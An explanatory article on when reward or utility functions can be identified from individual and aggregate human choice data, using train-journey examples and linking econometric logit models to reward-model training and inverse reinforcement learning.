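# Identifying reward functions from individual and aggregate human choice data

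## Choice data, random utility and what identifiable means

People's choices are a main source of evidence about what they value. Transport planners use choices to put a price on an hour of travel time, and firms use them to forecast demand for products not yet on sale. AI developers use them to train reward models, which score an AI system's outputs by how much people would like them. In each case, an analyst observes choices and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number for how much a person values it. Economists call the same rule a utility function, as Koyejo notes in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides.

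Preferences cannot always be inferred from choices, because two different sets of preferences can produce exactly the same choices. Collecting more data of the same kind will not help the analyst distinguish them. Whether this happens depends on whether the analyst can trace each choice to a person, how the options vary, and what question people answered.

### From a train journey to a formula

Suppose a traveller can take a £6 train that needs 50 minutes or a £10 train that needs 30. These two trains are her menu, the set of options on offer in one choice. Suppose also that her reward for a train is a weighted sum of its cost and its time:

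$$r = w_c \times \text{cost} + w_t \times \text{time}$$

The numbers $w_c$ and $w_t$ are her preference weights. If $w_c$ is −0.25 per pound and $w_t$ is −0.075 per minute, the slow train has a reward of −5.25 and the fast one −4.75, so the fast train is ahead by 0.5. The ratio of the weights, 0.075 to 0.25, means she would pay up to 30 pence to save a minute, or £18 to save an hour.

If she always took the option with the higher reward, she would take the fast train every day. Real people are less regular, so choice models add noise. In a random utility model, a person picks the option with the highest reward plus a random term. When the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of choosing option $i$ from menu $M$ takes the logit form:

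$$P(i \mid M) = \frac{\exp(\lambda r(i))}{\sum_{j \in M} \exp(\lambda r(j))}$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the scale, the size of reward differences relative to the noise. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. Choices reveal the weights only as multiplied by $\lambda$, so the example fixes $\lambda$ at 1. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

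$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\big(\lambda[r(i) - r(j)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Our traveller takes the fast train with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first model of this kind in 1927, with normal rather than Gumbel noise. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option model in 1952, and another psychologist, Duncan Luce, published his model in 1959. In a 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, the economist Daniel McFadden derived the many-option formula from a population of people who each maximise their own utility. He shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2000. The prize's background paper, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts two readings of the noise.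 Psychologists treated a person's behaviour as itself random, while McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the noise to represent whatever the analyst cannot see. Both readings lead to the same formula, but they have different implications for what someone does when facing the same menu again. On the first reading, our traveller takes the fast train on 62% of days. On the second, 62% of travellers who look like her to the analyst take it every day.

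Training a reward model applies the two-option formula to text. A labeller reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. A neural network gives each response a score, and training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all comparisons, which makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that this is maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit, the same procedure that economists apply to travel choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications fit one model to everybody's answers.

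### What identifiable means

Suppose an analyst watches the traveller face this one menu every day, for ever. The analyst learns a single number exactly, the 62%, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a reward gap of 0.5. But the gap does not determine the weights. A traveller with $w_c = -0.5$ and $w_t = -0.125$ also has a gap of 0.5 and takes the fast train just as often, yet values an hour at £15 instead of £18. The two sets of weights are observationally equivalent on this menu, meaning they produce the same distribution of data.

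A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) starts from what an analyst could learn from unlimited data of the type at hand, and asks whether that knowledge, together with the model, leaves only one possible value of the quantity. Let $\theta$ be people's preferences and $P_\theta$ the distribution of data that they generate. In statistics, Basse and Bojinov (2020) define $\theta$ in *A general theory of identification* as identifiable when no two values of $\theta$ share the same $P_\theta$.

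Often the analyst wants only some feature of the preferences, $g(\theta)$, and then a weaker condition will do:

$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; g(\theta) = g(\theta')$$

A feature of preferences is identifiable if all the sets of preferences that fit the data equally well agree on it, however many there are. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) uses the same criterion for a quite different estimation problem. In the traveller's example, the single menu identifies the reward gap but not the value of an hour.

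The absolute level of reward cannot be identified however many menus she faces, because adding 5 to every option's reward changes no choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that in reward modelling, comparisons determine rewards only up to such a shift, and only between items that are linked by comparisons. Suppose labellers compare poems with poems and computer programs with programs, and the analyst fits a separate score for every item. Adding 5 to every poem's score would not change any choice probability, so the data cannot show whether people value a given poem above a given program.

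A quantity that fails the test may still have bounds. The traveller takes the fast train more than half the time, so saving 20 minutes must be worth more than £4 to her, and saving an hour more than £12. If we assume only that she dislikes cost and delay, every value above £12 remains possible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) surveys methods for working with such sets of possible values. Better data can also shrink the set. If the alternative to the same slow train is a £10 train that takes 40 minutes, the £18 traveller takes the £10 train 44% of the time and the £15 traveller 32%, so the analyst can tell them apart using both menus.

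Estimation error is a separate problem, which shrinks as the sample grows. After 100 journeys, the observed share of fast trains will typically miss the true 62% by about five percentage points, and after 10,000 by about half a point. But more journeys on the original menu would not help distinguish £15 from £18. Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation because, if the data distribution doesn't determine a quantity, no estimator can converge to the right value as the sample grows.

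Identifiability is relative to a model, so a unique answer can still be false if the model is wrong. If the fast train is also more crowded, and the analyst's formula contains only cost and time, the estimated value of an hour will partly reflect the traveller's dislike of crowds. The logit form also assumes that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added, which is implausible when the third is a close substitute for one of them.

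An accurate forecast can hide mistakes of this sort. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) opened around San Francisco, McFadden's team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. In 1975 it carried 6.2%. But McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses.

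In a 1950 passage that Molinari quotes, the econometricians Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned against the temptation to choose a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. An assumption that does this may be reasonable, but it needs to be justified on other grounds.

### Four kinds of observation

An analyst who observes many choices by one person can learn that person's choice probabilities on every menu they face, provided that their preferences are stable and each choice is an independent draw. The analyst can then estimate the reward gap from choice frequencies. For example, 62 fast journeys and 38 slow ones give an estimate of $\log(62/38)$, or 0.49. But exact repetitions are scarce outside the laboratory. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) notes that many economic applications lack them, so analysts who want to use frequencies have to group similar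 situations.

Person-linked data contain several choices by each of many people, so the analyst can learn how choices go together within a person, for instance whether those who pay for the faster train also pay for a seat reservation. There may be only a few choices per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare two AI models' responses to a prompt, had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average.

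With one anonymous choice per person, the analyst learns only how likely a randomly selected person is to pick each option, which is the average of individual choice probabilities across the population. Much the same can be true when each labeller answered hundreds of questions, if the dataset doesn't record who gave which answers. Such datasets are common in AI training. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes real preference datasets as mixing anonymous annotators with very different tastes, and cites several papers showing that choices alone may then not be enough to determine the average preference.

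Market shares are the fractions of a population that choose each option from a menu, without any individual records. Sales figures by city are a typical example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an analyst who sees only the fraction of agents taking each action and wants to estimate the parameters of their utility.

### When totals are as good as individual records

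When each person chooses once from the same fixed menu and nothing else is known about anyone, a file with one row per person holds no more information than a table of totals.

Take a menu of $J$ options and $N$ people, selected independently at random. Let $P_j$ be the probability that a randomly selected person picks option $j$, whatever mix of preferences lies behind it, and let $N_j$ be the number who actually do. If $y_n$ is the choice in row $n$, the probability of the whole file is

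$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} P_{y_n} = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P_j^{N_j}$$

The right-hand side depends on the file only through the counts. Two files with the same counts are equally probable under any preferences, so the order of the rows gives no information about preferences. Someone who knew only that 62 travellers took the fast train and 38 the slow one could write those choices on 100 cards, shuffle them, and produce a file with the same statistical properties as the original. Statisticians therefore call the counts a sufficient statistic.

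The log-likelihood in McFadden's 1976 survey also depends on choices only through the number of times people chose each alternative in each setting. The textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* states that, without explanatory variables, the $J$ probabilities describe the model completely.

With several menus, the analyst needs one set of counts for each. Market shares are these counts divided by $N$. An analyst who has the shares without $N$ cannot tell how large the estimation error is, but this does not change what the data can identify.

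In reward-model training, the table of counts may be as long as the file of individual choices. Prompts and responses are typically unique, so most menus appear once and have counts of one and zero. The argument still holds in this case. If each labeller contributed one answer, deleting the labellers' identities from the file removes no information about preferences.

Individual rows add information beyond the totals when they contain more than a single choice, such as a link between choices made by the same person. Suppose 100 travellers choose between the two trains on two occasions, and the fast one gets 62 choices each time. If every traveller picks it with probability 62%, independently each time, about 38 will pick it twice. If 62 travellers always pick it and the rest never do, 62 will pick it twice. The totals are the same in both cases, so only data that link each person's choices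 can distinguish them.

Personal characteristics help too. McFadden criticized the older method of forecasting travel, which worked with flows between zones of a city. He objected that aggregation lost the connection between people's choices and their circumstances, such as whether they had a car available for a trip. The analyst does not strictly need individual rows to preserve this connection, because a table of counts split by car availability also does so.

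The remaining approach is to collect richer responses. A full ranking, a statement of how strongly someone prefers an option, and the time they took to decide all contain information that a tally of first choices leaves out.

### What the analyst wants to recover

If the menu and the population stay the same, last month's counts are enough to predict next month's shares, without any knowledge of preferences. Other purposes require more than these counts, and what they require varies.

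| Target | In the train example | A use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering of options | Fast train above slow train | Picking the single best option |
| Reward differences | A gap of 0.5 | Predicting how often a person picks each option; training a language model with a penalty |
| Trade-off rates | £18 for an hour saved | Valuing time savings in transport projects |
| Average reward | The mean, over travellers, of the reward from each train | Ranking options by benefit to a whole population |
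| Full distribution of preferences | How many travellers value an hour at £5, at £18, at £60 | Forecasting demand for a new option; adapting to a new person |

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that whether a language model's training needs the ordering of the rewards or their differences depends on the penalty. With no penalty, the optimal system always gives the top-scoring response, so only the top of the ordering matters. The usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, grows with the divergence between the new system's distribution of responses and the starting system's. The optimal system then multiplies the starting probability of each response $y$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, but doubling the differences makes the system favour high-scoring responses more heavily. Raheja and Pochhi call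 the reward "scale-free" because preferences depend only on differences, but the term is imprecise because differences still depend on the scale of the reward, though not on its level.

Trade-off rates are less demanding because they require only the ratio of two weights. Governments use these rates directly. *New appraisal values of travel time saving and reliability in Great Britain* (Batley, Bates, Bliemer et al., 2019) summarises a study for the UK Department for Transport that recommended national average values of travel time savings, derived from people's willingness to pay.

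Averaging rewards across people requires a unit that means the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, a gain of one for you does not offset a loss of one for me. Aiyer and Shao, who rank AI models by average reward, assume that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise parameter is known and the same for all users. Those assumptions make rewards comparable between people, which binary choices alone could not do.

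The full distribution of preferences is the most ambitious target and, given such a common unit, it determines all the others. Some uses need it. For example, the operator might add a £25 train that takes 15 minutes, which saves a quarter of an hour over the £10 train for an extra £15, or £60 an hour. The operator can't work out how many travellers would pay that just from knowing that they value an hour at £18 on average. Personalisation needs similar information. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), every person has their own Bradley-Terry reward function, and a system must infer a newcomer's from a handful of choices. Many reward functions fit so few choices, so the inference depends heavily on which ones are common in the population.

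## Recovering one person's preference weights

A traveller who chooses between two trains every morning for years gives an analyst nearly ideal data. If her preferences stay the same, each choice is an independent draw, and the analyst can set the fares and journey times, then the analyst can recover her preference weights up to a scale factor without knowing anything about other people.

### From choice frequencies to weights

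On some mornings the two trains take equally long and one is £1 cheaper. She takes the cheaper one 73% of the time. On other mornings the fares are equal and one train is 10 minutes faster, and she takes the faster one 88% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap:

$$\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1, \qquad \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

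Saving £1 is therefore worth 1 unit of reward to her, and saving 10 minutes is worth 2. Her weights are $w_c = -1$ per pound and $w_t = -0.2$ per minute, so a minute is worth 20 pence to her and an hour £12.

The weights also predict her choices on menus she has never faced. Two menus are just enough to determine two weights, so any further menu tests the model. If one train is £1 cheaper but 10 minutes slower, its reward is lower by 1, and she should take it 27% of the time. If she took it 40% of the time, the model would be wrong, perhaps because her reward isn't a weighted sum of cost and time or because the noise isn't logistic.

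A second traveller has the same tastes but twice the noise. Relative to the noise, his reward gaps are half as large, 0.5 and 1, so he takes the cheaper train 62% of the time and the faster one 73%. An analyst who again fixes $\lambda$ at 1 will estimate his weights as −0.5 and −0.1. Both are half of hers, but their ratio is the same, so a minute is still worth 20 pence.

To see why, let $s$ be the size of the noise. A person picks option $i$ over option $j$ when $r(i) + s\varepsilon_i$ exceeds $r(j) + s\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ are random terms of a standard size. Rearranging gives

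$$P(i \text{ over } j) = P\left(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < \frac{r(i) - r(j)}{s}\right) = F\left(\frac{r(i) - r(j)}{s}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two random terms. With Gumbel noise it is the logistic function, and $\lambda$ is $1/s$. The choice probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every reward, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, or if we double both the rewards and the noise, because the factor cancels in the division. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a set of lecture notes, points out that neither result depends on the distribution of the noise. If $F$ is known and strictly increasing, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one value of the reward gap divided by $s$. Choices on a menu therefore identify the difference in reward measured in units of noise, and nothing else about the rewards.

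This is why analysts usually set the scale to 1 before they estimate the weights. But Bierlaire warns in *Note on the scale parameter* that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. Suppose our first traveller chose the faster train 88% of the time in a quiet survey, but chooses with twice as much noise on a crowded platform. She would then take the faster train only 73% of the time, so the survey weights would overpredict her use of it, even though she values a minute the same as before.

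Trade-off rates avoid this problem because the scale cancels. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, generally gives willingness to pay for an attribute as its coefficient divided by the coefficient on income. But when the income coefficient is close to zero, small changes in it change the ratio a lot. If the traveller took the cheaper train only 52% of the time, a minute would be worth about £2.50 to her, and at 51% it would be worth £5. Even in the original example, 100 choices on each menu leave a typical error of 5 or 6 pence in the 20 pence estimate, and most real datasets have far fewer choices per person.

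### Which menus reveal the weights

Railways usually charge more for speed, which can make the weights impossible to recover. Suppose that whenever one train is £1 cheaper, it is also 10 minutes slower. Our first traveller takes the cheaper train 27% of the time, which gives the analyst a single equation:

$$-w_c + 10\,w_t = -1$$

Weights of −1 and −0.2 satisfy the equation. So do −3 and −0.4, which imply that a minute is worth 13 pence, and −0.5 and −0.15, which imply that it is worth 30 pence. Larger contrasts with the same ratio of saving to delay don't help, because a £2 saving with a 20-minute delay just doubles both sides of the equation.

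One menu that breaks the pattern, such as a £1 saving with a delay of only 5 minutes, is enough to recover the weights. Each menu of two options has a list of attribute differences. In general, recovering $d$ weights requires $d$ menus whose lists are linearly independent, meaning no list is a weighted sum of the others.

Menus can satisfy this condition and still be nearly useless for estimating the weights. Suppose the second menu again has a £1 saving, with a delay of 9.5 minutes instead of 10. The analyst must infer the time weight from a difference of 0.1 between two reward gaps. After 100 choices on each menu, the typical error in the estimated difference is about 0.3.

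Options often also differ in ways that the attributes don't capture. *Logit Model*, a set of econometrics lecture slides, gives the example of a person who travels to work by car or by bus. The log-odds of driving are a constant, plus one weight times the difference in travel time, plus another weight times the difference in cost. The constant represents whatever else she likes or dislikes about cars compared with buses. There are now three unknowns, so the analyst needs at least three menus. If the car always saved exactly 10 minutes, the analyst could not separate a liking for cars from a dislike of long journeys.

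Some options have no agreed list of attributes. A labeller who compares poems might respond to dozens of features that nobody has written down, so an analyst might instead fit a separate score to each poem. If each poem is drawn as a point, with a line between any two that the labeller has compared, the data identify the scores, up to a common shift, exactly when the lines connect all the points. For $n$ poems this takes at least $n-1$ different comparisons. If she prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap in score is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so the model implies that she would prefer A to C about 88% of the time, even if nobody has asked her to compare them. When two groups of options have no comparisons between them, as with the poems and computer programs in the previous section, repeated choices from a single menu containing one option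 from each group would connect their scores.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) combines the condition on attributes and the condition on comparisons into a single measure, the connectivity degree. It is based on a ratio calculated for any two candidate reward functions. The numerator is the average squared difference between their reward gaps on the pairs that people actually compared. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two functions over the responses on which the analyst will use the reward. The connectivity degree is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can fit the comparisons almost equally well and yet diverge on the responses where the analyst will use them.

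When each item has its own score, the connectivity degree is equivalent to the Fiedler value, a standard index of how well connected the network is. It is zero when the network splits into separate pieces. When the score is a weighted sum of attributes, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when some attributes always vary together. Pukdee and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the estimation error that is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree, so the measure identifies both data that cannot determine the preferences and data that barely help to estimate them.

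They calculated it for four public datasets of comparisons between pieces of text. None of these datasets records the choices of a single person, but the requirement that comparisons connect the options is the same. From each dataset they took 10,000 comparisons, trained a simple reward model, and tested it on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, had low connectivity to the test data, and the models trained on them were right 74% and 75% of the time. SHP had much higher connectivity, and its model was right 78% of the time despite smaller reward gaps. UltraFeedback's own training data had lower connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, and its model was right 82% of the time. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF even though it had about a quarter of the connectivity.

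### No noise, or noise of another shape

The calculation from log-odds works only if the traveller sometimes takes the worse option. If she never does, the log-odds are infinite, and each menu gives only an inequality. Suppose one train takes 10 minutes longer than the other, and she always takes the faster train when the slower one is £1.80 cheaper but always takes the slower one when it is £2.20 cheaper. A minute must then be worth between 18 and 22 pence to her. Menus with finer price steps would narrow this range as far as the analyst likes, but they would not determine the scale of the weights, because weights of −1 and −0.2 predict exactly the same choices as −100 and −20.

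Choices reveal even less when each option has its own score. If she chooses among three poems with perfect consistency, the analyst learns that she ranks A above B and B above C, but not by how much, because any scores in that order fit her choices. Noise is therefore useful, since how often she chooses the lower-ranked poem shows how large the differences are.

A noisy person can also make perfectly consistent choices for a while. Somebody who takes the better option 95% of the time has a 36% chance of taking it 20 times out of 20. Such a run is good evidence against a choice probability below about 86%, or a reward gap below 1.8, but it sets no upper limit on the gap. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate in this case, because larger weights always fit slightly better. Developers can get a finite estimate by penalising large weights, but its size then depends on the penalty.

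The estimated reward gaps also depend on the shape of the noise. If the difference between the random terms is normal with variance 1, rather than logistic, the traveller's 73% and 88% correspond to reward gaps of 0.61 and 1.17. Most of the change comes from a difference in scale. The textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* explains that the standard logistic distribution has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, so coefficients from the two models differ by roughly the ratio of their scale factors. The value of a minute barely changes, from 20 pence to 19.

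The gap widens for lopsided choices, because the two distributions differ most in their tails. If she took the faster train 99% of the time, logistic noise would imply 46 pence a minute and normal noise 38 pence. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the noise can avoid the problem by looking for menus on which she is evenly split. If she takes the slower train half the time when it is £2 cheaper and takes 10 minutes longer, a minute is worth 20 pence under any noise that favours neither option. The analyst can also look for savings that she chooses equally often. If she is offered a £2 saving and a 10-minute saving separately and takes each 88% of the time, they are worth the same to her, provided the noise has the same distribution on both menus.

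That proviso could fail because fares are easy to compare, while journey times may require some arithmetic, so she might make more mistakes about time. Her choice frequencies would then understate the importance of time relative to money, though the evenly split menu would still give the right answer.

### Comparing one person with another

The second traveller had weights of −0.5 and −0.1, half the size of the first traveller's. In the example, this was because his choices were noisier, but someone with the usual amount of noise who cared half as much about both money and time would make the same choices. No menu can distinguish him from that person, because only the ratio of reward to noise affects what they choose.

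Data can still rule out a pure difference in scale. Suppose he took the cheaper train 62% of the time, as before, but the faster one 88% of the time. His weights would be −0.5 and −0.2, so he would value a minute at 40 pence, and his tastes must differ from hers. But the analyst could not tell whether he cares less about money than she does, or cares equally about money and more about time but chooses more noisily.

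This ambiguity can change a collective decision. Suppose the two travellers must share one of two holiday cottages. Anna would choose the cottage by the sea 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1 in units of her own noise. Ben would choose the one in the mountains 88% of the time, a gap of 2 in units of his. The same choice data are compatible with either cottage having the higher total reward, depending on how Ben's noise compares with Anna's. If their noise is equal, the mountain cottage has the higher total. If Ben's noise is half of Anna's, his gap is 1 in her units and the totals are equal. If it is a quarter of hers, the seaside cottage has the higher total.

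The analyst has to supply the missing unit by assumption, for example that everyone's choices are equally noisy or that a pound is worth the same to everyone. The second assumption is convenient in transport studies, but it gives a rich traveller's comfort more weight than a poor traveller's if the rich traveller will pay more for it. The analyst can instead assume that people share the same tastes. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models in which two groups of respondents have the same underlying preferences but different amounts of noise. The ratio of the two groups' estimated weights then gives their relative noise.

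Economists have disagreed about how far statistical modelling can replace such assumptions. Much of this debate concerns the mixed logit model, in which each person follows a logit model but the weights vary across the population. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, responded to researchers who believed that much of this variation was a pure scale effect, with some consumers choosing more randomly than others. They built a model that let both scale and tastes vary, and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets.

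In *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) accept that people differ in scale but call attempts to separate these differences from tastes "misguided". In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2017) show that mixed logit already allows for differences in scale if its weights can be correlated, and that the generalised model is a restricted form of it. A person whose choices are noisy has small weights on everything, so variation in noise makes the weights rise and fall together across people. But the cost and time weights could also be correlated because people who care strongly about money tend to care strongly about time. We cannot tell which explanation is correct from a better fit to the data, and Hess and Rose have the stronger case on this point.

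### When mistakes are systematic

All these calculations treat mistakes as random. Suppose the first traveller values a minute at 40 pence but always believes a faster train will save half as much time as it does. She sees a 10-minute saving as 5 minutes, and takes the faster train 88% of the time. She would make the same choices as a traveller who values a minute at 20 pence and reads the timetable correctly. Changing the fares and journey times would not distinguish the two, because the misperception and the time weight always appear multiplied together.

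Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a general argument. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Even an analyst who knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation cannot recover $R$ from that behaviour alone, because any reward function fits it when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour.

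Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. In another, she is perfectly rational, but her only goal is to do whatever she in fact does. In a third, her goals are reversed and she systematically fails at them. For example, the traveller might love high fares and long delays but usually pick the train she likes less. In the logit formula, this reversal negates both $\lambda$ and every reward, which leaves their product unchanged.

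Such pairs make the same predictions, so they are harmless for forecasting. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that no data will change the relative probability of two theories like these. But acting on the wrong reward can do harm, since a system that served the reversed traveller would book her on slow, expensive trains. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does, some reward function it cannot rule out makes its shortfall from the best achievable outcome at least half the largest possible shortfall.

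Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, because a program that generates the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce them. They then argue that a realistic account of a person is longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is a conjecture with informal support. The problem posed by the reversed pair does not depend on it, because turning a realistic account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, which leaves the two almost equally simple.

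Preferences can still be inferred, but only by combining choices with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and errors, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Hardly anyone would object, for example, to assuming that travellers prefer to pay less, which is enough to rule out the reversed traveller.

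Other evidence can help separate mistakes from preferences. The analyst could ask the traveller how much time she thinks the faster train saves, or show her the correct figure and see what she chooses next. If she had been estimating only half the true saving, she would now take the faster train about 98% of the time instead of 88%. Interpreting this change still requires assuming that her informed choices reflect her preferences better than her uninformed ones, but this is a much weaker assumption than that she never errs systematically.

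People's own judgements of their errors are less dependable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

A more formal approach is to model a particular error and estimate it along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that did this for short-sighted planning and for giving too much weight to the near future. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, do it for false beliefs. In their example, a person compares two short paths of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers the path that ends at the left edge.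 An analyst who assumed her beliefs were correct would conclude that she values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead divide each path's value into the reward collected along it and the further reward she expects from where it ends. Her false belief then affects only the expected further reward, not the reward function. This assumes that she judges each path by the future she imagines for it.

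## Recovering rewards from choices about sequences of actions

A labeller who compares two recordings of a robot at work is judging whole sequences of movements, but developers may want a reward for each movement. Similarly, a traveller chooses between whole train journeys, but an analyst may want to know how much she values each leg.

At each step, the person or machine is in a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. The reward function now gives a number to each step rather than to each option. The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

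$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected return.

If people compare whole sequences by their returns, with logistic noise, choice frequencies determine the returns up to a constant, with the scale fixed at 1, just as they determined the rewards of single options. But they do not necessarily determine the reward of each step.

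### Moving reward from one step to another

Suppose the traveller goes from home to the office and changes trains at either Ash or Beech. Her discount factor is 0.9 per leg. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| Leg | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to Ash | −2 | 7 |
| Ash to office | 5 | −5 |
| Home to Beech | −1 | −1 |
| Beech to office | 2 | 2 |

With the original rewards, the return via Ash is −2 + 0.9 × 5, or 2.5. With the altered rewards, it is 7 − 0.9 × 5, which is also 2.5. The return via Beech is 0.8 in both cases, so she still goes via Ash 85% of the time. Yet her preferences differ between the two columns. She puts up with the first leg for the sake of the second under the original rewards, but loves the first leg and hates the second under the altered ones.

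The altered column gives Ash a credit of 10. The leg that arrives there gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the leg that leaves loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. This is an example of potential shaping. In general, we pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, its potential, with zero for states where sequences end, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $n$ steps the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

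$$G' = G + \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The final potential of a complete sequence is zero, so if every starting state has the same potential, all returns shift by the same amount and no comparison between sequences changes.

Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it never changes the best policy. A system that books the traveller's journeys to the office would therefore send her via Ash with either column, but the alteration is harmless only as long as no journey can end at Ash. If she could end her journey there with no further reward, stopping would have a return of −2 under the original rewards, which is worse than going on. Under the altered rewards it would have a return of 7, so the system would leave her at Ash.

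Her choices between parts of a journey would distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones. If she judged each first leg only by its own reward, she would prefer the leg to Ash 27% of the time under the original rewards and almost always under the altered ones.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to the reward function leave each of several kinds of data unchanged. It assumes unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the model predicts. The table gives the main results, leaving aside rewards for steps that can never happen.

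| Data | Changes that the analyst cannot detect | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of every length | None | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rescaling; in some environments, any change that preserves the order and signs of the rewards | Not always |
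| Demonstrations by a noisy planner | Potential shaping; shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a perfect planner who uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |

The right-hand column applies the first section's test for a feature of preferences, under which the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy.

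Noiseless comparisons can fail this test when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of choosing between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins otherwise. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is better, and if it is worth 9, the safe action is better. Someone who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her comparisons don't show which action is better. If her comparisons were noisy, how often she made mistakes would reveal how much winning is worth.

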